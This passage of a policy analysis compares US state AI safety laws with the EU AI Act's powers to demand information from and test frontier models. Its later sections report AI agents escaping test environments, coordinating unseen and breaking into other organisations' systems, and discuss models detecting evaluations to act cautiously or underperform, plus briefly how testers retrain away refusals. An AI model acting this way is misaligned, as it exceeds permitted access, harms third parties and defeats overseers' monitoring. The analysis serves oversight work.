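Under the enacted text, both the audit requirement and the duty to have a framework start in 2028, although DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) mentions that date only for the audits. The requirements for transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports take effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. The later start for frameworks will have little effect on a company that already publishes one for California.

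The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 sets the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor therefore has a reason to compare the published result of the weapons test with the company's records. The developer may impose security conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, restricting notes and forbidding copies.

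The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework;
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest;
- the method and the nature of the information reviewed;
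- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The description of the method will probably show whether the auditor read test logs or relied on interviews with managers.

The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The state therefore receives the same document that anyone can download. Another clause gives both offices access to the report "with redactions, upon request", which seems to add nothing because they already have a redacted copy.

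DLA Piper also concludes that no state body has an explicit right to unredacted reports. Yet if the Attorney General or the agency holds an unredacted report or any of the auditor's working papers, the Act exempts them from public records requests. The drafters evidently expected that the state might acquire such material, perhaps through a lawsuit or an employee, even though the Act gives officials no way to request it.

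### Deadlines and filings compared

All three laws require developers to review their framework every year, publish material changes to it within 30 days, publish a transparency report by the day of release, and notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent danger to life. The laws differ on the following points.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
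|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the agency agrees to |
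| Ordinary incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief, also to the Attorney General |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Express official right to unredacted documents | None | None | None |
| State's first yearly report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

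### How far each state could check the weapons test

The opening section set out three questions to ask about any power: who chooses the evidence, whether the authority can get access to the underlying record or the model, and what happens if a developer refuses or gives false information.

Under California's SB 53, the developer chooses almost everything that officials see, except for reports from the public and from employees. The law gives officials no right to demand test logs or access to the model, so a developer that refuses to hand over the logs faces no penalty under it. A false statement can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

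New York's requirements are currently almost the same as California's, but the penalties for repeat violations are higher and California's protection for employees is missing. The office could use its rule-making power to change the requirements, for instance by making developers file more detail after an incident. It would then decide what information to request, but developers would still write the reports themselves.

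In Illinois the auditor can examine the underlying records and would have to report a skipped weapons test if it amounted to a material deviation. But if the developer redacted that finding from the auditor's report on public safety grounds, the Attorney General would know only that something was missing and perhaps what kind of information it was. A developer faces a penalty for skipping the audit altogether, but not for refusing information to the state.

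None of these laws provides for the state to test the model, so the reports they require can't show whether the test for weapons risks was good enough to find them.

### California's two auditor laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. The agency must also have procedures for deciding whether to suspend or remove organisations, for example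 over misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a separate commission to write standards for the audits.

A designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding. It may redact this report, and the law does not require it to hand over its findings about a developer. SB 813 also expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or operating a model in California. A developer may still want one, because a court hearing a claim for harm caused by an AI system must treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

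California's AB 1405, listed as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. Auditors must register and meet related requirements, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a law firm's summary. An analysis for the California Legislature explains that the April 2025 version would have allowed an auditor to disclose a client's information in response to a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry. If the final text kept that exception, an auditor could answer a regulator without breaching confidentiality, but the exception would not give the regulator a right to demand the information.

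Together the two laws may make private audits more trustworthy, but SB 813 gives officials no new access to developers' records or models. Other governments are considering similar systems. DLA Piper mentions a Virginia law that orders a study of such a system, and a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", that would have the federal government license auditors and would require large developers to hire them.

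### The argument over audits and access

Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed the 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, and Transparency Coalition.ai supported it.

The main argument against giving officials access is that it creates security risks. A full account of how a model was tested for weapons risks might show a reader which questions came closest to producing something dangerous, and a full description of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them. Each additional copy of these documents gives attackers another target, and a state emergency agency may be easier to break into than a leading AI company. California's legislature accepted part of this argument when it exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, finding that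 their disclosure could threaten public safety.

This is a good argument against publication, but a weaker one against letting a few officials read the documents. All three states already trust their staff with confidential summaries of risks from unreleased models. As a compromise, the states could borrow from the security conditions that Illinois lets developers impose on auditors, and have an official read the unredacted report at the company's offices without taking notes or copies away. They could also copy section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which makes leaks a crime. Their own laws contain duties of care but no comparable offence.

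A second objection is that audits cost money and there is no agreed standard for a good one. Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act as a whole was not specific enough, and that complaint applies especially to audits. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but does not specify what those require for a biological weapons test. California has until 1 January 2028 to produce its criteria for who is competent to do such work, the day the duty to hire an auditor begins in Illinois. The first audits may therefore differ a lot in depth, and a company could choose an undemanding auditor without breaking any rule on independence.

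The lawmakers behind these measures reply that voluntary disclosure has not been enough. In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. To address the objection about cost, it placed the heavier duties on the largest companies. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued in a press release that California had to act because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. He also told CIO Dive that AI models need more oversight as the public learns about the dangers.

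These replies make a general case for outside scrutiny, which legislators have found persuasive. The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the replies do not explain why an auditor paid by the developer may read the complete record when the Attorney General, who enforces the law, may not.

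## Demanding documents and answers: Article 91 of the EU AI Act

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and answers from any developer of a general-purpose AI model, and the developer must supply them. This power covers records that officials in California, New York and Illinois have no express right to see. According to the Commission, the rules apply to every company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are.

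The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026 and first used it about three weeks later. In November it sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers whose models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests.

### What developers must already have on file

The Commission can start by asking for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require. Article 53 applies to all developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. They must also tell companies that build the model into their own products what the model can and cannot do.

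Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission expects them to address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer of such a model should therefore have records of a test like the weapons test in the opening section. Biden's 2023 order only required developers to report tests they had chosen to run, but under the AI Act, a developer that says it has no such test may be admitting a breach.

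A voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how to meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and commits signatories to write a safety framework and a report on each model. Developers that have not signed must comply in some other way, so officials will find it harder to know in advance which documents to request from them.

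Some developers may legally have fewer documents to give the Commission. The Act exempts developers of certain open-source models from some of the documentation duties, unless the models have systemic risk. Developers also have a transition period for models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025, so some documents about those models may not be required yet.

### How a request works

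Before sending a request, the AI Office may choose to start a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Article 91 does not specify what this involves. Officials could use the dialogue to learn how the company names its model versions or where it stores its test results, so that they can request the right records. However, the company also learns what interests the officials before it has any duty to answer.

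The request itself must contain five things, according to the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 91:

- the legal basis;
- the purpose;
- the information required;
- the period for answering;
- the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

These requirements protect the company against an open-ended search, but the third also helps the Commission. A general description could fully answer a question about how a company tests for weapons risks, but if officials ask for every output from the June test, leaving one out makes the answer incomplete and the company liable. The Commission chooses the deadline, since Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum.

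The Commission may also request "any additional information", which seems to include written answers to new questions as well as existing records. The information must be necessary to assess compliance with the Act. That is easy to show for the weapons test, because Article 55 requires evaluations. It would probably be harder to show for a developer's plans for a model it may train next year. The Commerce Department's draft rule would have covered such plans as part of a study of American industry.

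The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also start a request, but it cannot write to a company itself. It must give reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks. Under the panel's procedural rules, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*, the AI Office first assesses whether to issue the request. Article 91 allows the Commission to issue it but does not require it to. The panel could still be useful, because an expert who reads a developer's published results may notice a gap that officials have missed.

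The developer, or its representative in the EU, must answer. The company's management or lawyers, rather than the engineer who ran the weapons test, would reply to a question about it. Unlike section 705 of the US Defense Production Act, Article 91 gives no power to question that engineer.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office had tried informal contact first. In March 2026 one of its officials said some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). They hesitated even over the training-data summary, which they were already legally required to publish.

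The Commission sent the first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; Wright, 2026, *AI Round-Up*). A law firm's commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, but this is too late. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published the following weekend.

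The requests covered two subjects. The security questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said that the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- how they take account of safety recommendations from outside the company;
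- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The other questions concerned copyright and training data. According to Euractiv, they went to developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal enquiries about copyright.

Accounts also differ on how many companies received each set. Euractiv and the Mondaq commentary both state that more than 30 received the copyright questions. But the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used that figure for all the requests together, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also cites a spokesman for a total of more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia. Both versions could be true if nearly every recipient got the copyright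 questions and a smaller group also got the security questions. This is consistent with Mätzler's account that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

It is less clear which advanced developers the Commission left out. In August Virkkunen said not every developer had received a request, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some for months. In November she said the security questions had gone to all the main AI companies. If a company did avoid a formal request because it was cooperating informally, it also avoided having to answer under threat of a fine.

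Officials need no legal power to see whether a training-data summary is missing, because they can look at the developer's website. The formal request adds a deadline and a duty to explain. Officials cannot see from outside how a company protects its model weights, so they depend much more on the company's answers about security. In public, Virkkunen and her spokesmen have described questions about the companies' practices and have not mentioned demands for test logs or internal messages. If the letters contained only such questions, the companies wrote all the evidence themselves, on topics the Commission chose.

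The question about outside evaluators' access may be the most useful for checking a developer's claims, because the answer helps officials judge how far to rely on a laboratory's confirmation of a test. The laboratory also knows what access it had, so it could contradict a developer that exaggerated.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies, and by 9 November Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered. The AI Office has a fairly small staff for this work. It has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of that unit have technical backgrounds, which should help them notice evasive answers about security.

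### Whether a "simple request" binds

The AI Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose law firm represents developers of general-purpose models. In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request until the Commission adopts a formal decision, so a recipient might have thought the same rule applied here.

The AI Act does contain such a rule, but for AI systems, not models. Under Article 75, the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. It can seek information about these systems through either a simple request or a formal decision. According to the Mondaq commentary, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but if it does, the Commission can fine it for incorrect or misleading information. After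 a formal decision, the Commission can also fine the company for an incomplete answer.

Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and the developer "shall supply" the information. This duty applies whatever the heading on the letter. OpenAI could therefore decline a simple request about ChatGPT, which is a system, but not an Article 91 request about the model it runs on.

The consequences of staying silent are less certain. Euractiv reports that companies have a legal duty to answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for silence. The Mondaq commentary mentions no second request and lists ignoring a request among the grounds for a fine. Article 91 gives some support to Euractiv's version, because it requires the request to warn about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not about fines for silence. That omission does not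 make the first request voluntary. Perhaps "simple" only marks the first, milder step in the Commission's practice. Every recipient replied, so the Commission has not had to respond to a company's silence.

### The summer incidents and the questions of November

The August requests followed several security incidents involving AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In mid-July, OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of July, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests.

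Commission officials told reporters at the time that both companies had informed them of the incidents before they became public, and that the Commission would consider whether to follow up more formally, according to a report on Euronext. Until then, the companies had provided their accounts voluntarily.

In October, the press began to describe a formal inquiry into the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over them. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, the AI Office had sent requests because it was not satisfied with the documents that the companies had disclosed voluntarily. However, the requests that Virkkunen described in Dublin that month covered the same topics as in August (security, outside evaluation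 and monitoring), so she was probably talking about the August letters. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such incidents at all.

On Friday 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents directly. Virkkunen announced this the following Monday to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* both come from that meeting. A Commission spokesperson later gave more detail, which Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises. The Commission wanted to know:

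- how many incidents had occurred;
- which of them had affected the EU;
- which models had caused them;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards;
- what the companies knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Answers to these questions are easier to check than answers to the August questions. A company can describe its security practices at length without saying anything an outsider could disprove. An incident count is specific, so if the Commission knows of an incident the company left out, it has evidence that the answer is incomplete.

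Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. She said the Commission still had to ask for information because the reports had not given it a complete picture. The Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. She added that other companies had had incidents too.

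Virkkunen's statement is consistent with what the officials said in July. They were speaking about the two incidents then in the news, while she was speaking about several months of incidents, including some at other companies.

### What a company does not know

An order to hand over information is of little use if the company does not have it. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. If the Commission had already had its powers and had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether any of its models had attacked another company, OpenAI could honestly have answered that it knew of no such case. A search of its incident files would not have revealed its agents' probable role.

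This gives developers a reason to monitor less, because a developer that watches its agents closely finds more incidents to report, while a careless one can truthfully report fewer. The Commission can counter this by asking how a developer monitors its models as well as what it has found. Its August questions on monitoring concerned models already on the market, but the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests. The November question about models that are becoming harder to monitor addresses the problem more directly, because developers' records will become less reliable as evidence if they can no longer see what their models do.

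A company may also know about an incident and leave it out. The threat of a fine discourages this, but the Commission has to discover the omission first. It therefore needs information from people whom the developer doesn't control, such as journalists and the victims of an attack. The AI Office has opened some channels for reports. Mätzler mentions a tool for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer under Article 89. If an employee reported an unlisted incident, officials could compare that report with the company's count. Incidents that nobody notices would still be missing.

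In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results, and the Commission to follow its requests with stronger measures where needed, from testing models to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter.

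The criticism fits the August questions well, at least as the Commission has publicly described them. It is less convincing against Article 91 itself, because the Commission could use the same power to demand test logs, incident tickets and internal messages from the days of an attack. Those records would be better evidence than a new statement from the legal department.

In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. The Commission made its next publicised requests on 2 December, under a different law. It used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

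## Testing the model itself: Article 92 of the EU AI Act

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission test a model directly, using questions that the developer has never seen. Officials may then find an ability that the developer missed or did not report. Requests for information are more limited because a company can hand over only what it knows and has kept.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. It had adopted detailed rules for testing models and chosen contractors to design some of the tests.

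### When the AI Office may test a model

Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models on two grounds. The Office may assess whether the developer of any such model complies with the AI Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level without having to request documents first, but only for models that the Act classes as posing such risks.

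The Act does not define "insufficient". An answer is clearly insufficient if the company left something out. A complete and honest answer could also be insufficient if it shows that the company's own test was too weak to settle the question. If such an answer counted as sufficient, a company could avoid a compliance evaluation by running a weak test and describing it accurately.

The AI Office may investigate systemic risks "in particular" after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. The words "in particular" suggest that it can also start an investigation without an alert. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a guide by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, which has to contain a justification and the relevant facts.

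Article 92 requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, in which each member state has a representative, before any evaluation. The Office does not need the Board's consent to proceed.

As under Article 91, the AI Office may then hold a structured dialogue, in this case about the developer's internal testing and safeguards. A developer with something to hide could use this time to alter the model.

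Finally, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. Article 91 does not require requests for information to mention fines for failing to reply, so it is clearer under Article 92 that refusal can lead to a fine.

The European Commission may have difficulty testing a model that a company keeps to itself, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

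### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which other programs use to send the model questions and receive its answers. The Commission can also request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but the article does not mention weights.

The Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which mentions weights. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the power to test. A developer that wanted to withhold its weights could argue that the Commission had given itself more power than the Act allows. This argument looks fairly weak because the Act's wording is open-ended.

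Article 2 of the regulation lists six kinds of access without defining them. The table gives their likely meaning.

| Kind of access | What testers can do | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| API | Put large numbers of questions to the model automatically | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools that the company gives only to its staff | How the model reaches its answers, if the tools do not show this |
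| Source code | Read how the company trains, runs and filters the model | What the model can do, because the code does not contain the weights |
| Weights | Run the model without filters, retrain it and examine its internal calculations | Which version and which filters customers get |
| Hosting infrastructure | See which version is running and what surrounds it | How the model behaves in situations that nobody has tried |
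| System state during an interaction | Look at and change the information the model is working with | How the model would have behaved without the change |

The kind of access matters because a tester using the public version of a model can't tell why a request was refused. If the tester asks for help with a biological weapon and gets a refusal, the model may lack the necessary information, it may have the information but have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its output.

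A tester who has the weights can find out whether a model fails to answer a question because a filter blocks the answer, because it was trained to refuse, or because it lacks the knowledge. The tester runs the model without the filter and, if it still refuses, retrains it briefly on examples of answered questions until it stops refusing. If the answers are still useless, the model probably lacks the knowledge. The difference matters for public safety because anyone who stole the weights could do the same retraining, and a customer might find a phrasing that gets past the refusals.

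The regulation mentions employees' own access, which gives officials a convenient standard, though not an upper limit. If a researcher at the company can switch off the filters, the company can hardly tell the Commission that doing so is technically impossible.

A developer could also grant testers broad access but make it useless by limiting how many questions they can send per hour, suspending their account for asking about weapons, or making them accept terms of use that forbid such questions. Article 2 therefore requires developers to ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission's decision may also set minimum requirements for how fast the model answers and how many questions it can handle.

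The number of attempts a tester can make strongly affects what a test can find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 500 attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.998^*n*. That chance is about 10% with 50 attempts and about 95% with 1,500. At a limit of ten attempts an hour, 1,500 attempts at a single question would take more than six days, and repeating this for 100 questions would take more than a year and a half.

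Under the regulation, the Commission may also require the developer to disable any logging that could track the testers' access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With such logs, the developer could read the Commission's questions and train the model to refuse them. It might also recognise the testers' account and give it a more cautious version of the model.

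Switching off logs under this rule could hide a theft, because companies use them to notice intruders. It may also leave the Commission with the only record of the test, so the testers need to document every attempt carefully in case the developer later disputes a result.

### From a doubtful result to a finding

Suppose the AI Office has asked the developer described in the opening section for the records of its weapons test. They show that the model refused in all 50 attempts, all of which used the version that the company had trained to refuse dangerous requests. The developer has answered fully and honestly, but officials still do not know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

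If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the AI Office could rely on either ground in Article 92. It consults the Board and learns, in a short dialogue with the company, that the company still has a copy of the model from before the refusal training. In its decision, the Commission asks for the weights of that copy and of the released version, and for enough computing capacity to run and retrain them. It also sets a deadline and tells the company to stop logging the testers' questions. The company can ask for more time, but it must give reasons, and the Commission must consider whether a delay would harm the investigation.

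The testers begin by repeating the developer's 50 attempts on the released version. If the model refuses again, the company probably reported those attempts accurately. Next they make 1,500 attempts on the copy without refusal training, using new questions written by biologists. They also retrain the released version so that it no longer refuses, as someone who stole the model might, and ask it the same questions. Specialists then mark the answers without knowing which version produced them.

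If the copy without refusal training gives useful help in 90 of the 1,500 attempts, or 6%, the developer reported its test accurately but drew the wrong conclusion about the model. The Commission could conclude that the developer's evaluation fell short of what Article 55 requires. It could then ask the developer to reduce the risk, perhaps by protecting the weights better. In the most extreme case, as Christoph explains, Article 93 allows the Commission to have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

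If the released version answers questions that the developer reported as refused, officials may doubt that the developer reported honestly. But the developer may have changed the model since June, or the June result may have been due to chance. Officials would have to check the logs of the original test to find out.

If all 1,500 attempts fail, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below one in 500, but only for the questions and methods they used. This is much better evidence than 50 refusals, although it does not prove that the model cannot help.

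### What a test leaves open

A test result applies to the version tested. Developers update their models often, and a change in training can alter a model's knowledge or the requests it refuses. By the end of a two-month test, customers may no longer be using that version.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has already had this problem. In September 2026 it began testing Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), ENISA did not get access to the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA's access depended on an agreement with Anthropic. An Article 92 decision could have named the newer version, but Anthropic might have released another one before the testers finished.

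A dishonest developer could also hand over a different version from the one it sells. The testers could put the same questions to the model they received and the public product, then compare the answers. Access to the hosting infrastructure would be more reliable, because they could see which files the company's machines load. They could also record a digital fingerprint of those files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the weights, and check it again later. The regulation does not mention fingerprints, but the Commission's power to specify technical means and conditions seems wide enough to cover them.

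Officials also cannot easily tell whether the testers drew out everything the model can do. A model may fail a task when asked directly but succeed when it has search tools, more time or a better-worded question. Officials therefore learn less from a failure than from a success, because even repeated failures may only reflect the testers' methods. The developer's own engineers may know more effective methods, since they have worked with the model for months.

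In an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen acknowledged that models had become so advanced that they were getting harder to evaluate, and that evaluation required a very high level of expertise and enough time. The Commission therefore sent companies guidance on external evaluation along with its August requests.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Test tasks often contain clues that a capable model could use to recognise them, such as an invented company or a problem neater than real work. The model might then act more cautiously than it would with a customer, or perform worse than it can. The testers would record the model as safe and have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

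The events of summer 2026 give officials a reason to take hidden behaviour seriously. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated on message boards for months, without anyone noticing, before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI missed this even though it had far better access to its agents than an outside tester would normally have. However, the case does not establish that the agents knew when someone was testing them. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about such incidents and about monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

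Deep access gives testers some help with this problem. Because they can change the system state, they can remove a suspicious detail mid-task and see whether the model behaves differently. With the weights, they can look for patterns in the model's calculations that appear only during tests. Such methods require specialists, and a model that shows no difference may still have detected the test from a clue that the testers did not think of.

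### Who would do the testing

The AI Office has a small team for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. This is probably the same group as the AI safety unit, which now has about 40 people. Virkkunen told TVN24 that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the security questions in August, so the unit has roughly four people per company. The same staff also have to read the companies' replies and follow up on incidents.

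Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter on enforcement, considers this far too few. Christoph reports that it recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the present number. He thinks qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer than the staff. If he is right, the Commission could not solve the problem quickly by spending more on contractors, because it would compete with other governments and the developers for the same people.

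Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, is impatient too. He said that enforcement was not at the level he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Voss belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen.

In July the AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, as its lead scientific adviser. His job includes supporting model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission also lists him as a member of the scientific panel.

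The panel has expertise in capability evaluation, cyberattacks and measuring computing power, among other subjects. Its members serve renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia. The Commission may appoint them as evaluators without publishing the call for applications that is normally required. This could save weeks in an urgent case, although people with university posts may not be free for a long test.

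Article 4 of the implementing regulation gives the Commission two ways to engage other experts. It can publish a call, choose people who meet its criteria and keep them on a standing list, from which it can later appoint them without a new selection. It can also buy evaluations through public procurement.

The Commission had already used procurement to prepare for its new powers. In the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, a tender notice, the AI Office sought contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models. The tender was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It had six parts, of which five covered particular risks:

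- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI.

SecureBio (2026), which develops tests for biological threats, announced in February that it was in the group that won the first part. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the group. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, won work on sociotechnical risks. Officials who doubted the developer's weapons test might therefore have suitable questions ready. Winning a contract to design tests does not seem to make a company an Article 92 evaluator automatically, since the Commission must also consider the independence of every expert it appoints.

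Testers also need powerful computers to run a frontier model, and more computing power still to retrain one. If the Commission has no computers of its own, its testers have to use the developer's, where the developer could watch or interfere. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), summarising a report by the German news site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission gave no details of which models it would test there.

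### The risk to secrets and weights

Developers can object that such wide access is dangerous because it could help someone steal the weights. Anthropic, for example, limited its Mythos model to vetted institutions because it feared that attackers would use it to exploit software flaws. If a government tester kept a copy on a poorly protected computer, attackers could get the model despite that restriction.

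Article 2 limits the risk somewhat by requiring that access be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so a question about a filter would not normally justify a request for the weights. The Commission must also specify in its decision exactly what it wants, which allows the developer to challenge a demand that seems excessive.

Article 3 sets rules for the outside experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person or organisation has, or can use, information security protocols. The expert must promise to keep sensitive information confidential and to maintain the security measures throughout the appointment. The AI Act's own confidentiality rules apply, as does Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which imposes professional secrecy. If an expert fails to protect confidential information, the Commission may end the appointment.

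How well these safeguards work depends heavily on how the Commission applies them. Dismissing an expert after a leak would not recover the weights, so security has to prevent leaks, but Article 3 does not say how strong it must be. A protocol that suits ordinary business documents would be inadequate for weights that foreign intelligence services might want.

Article 3 also requires experts to be independent. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts between the expert and a developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert's earlier work for the Commission. Each expert must declare any interests.

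A past contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably deliberate, because people often learn to test frontier models by working for their developers. If the Commission excluded everyone with a recent contract, it might have few competent testers. But an expert who hopes for another contract from the developer may hesitate to report a bad result, and one who works for a rival may be too eager to find one.

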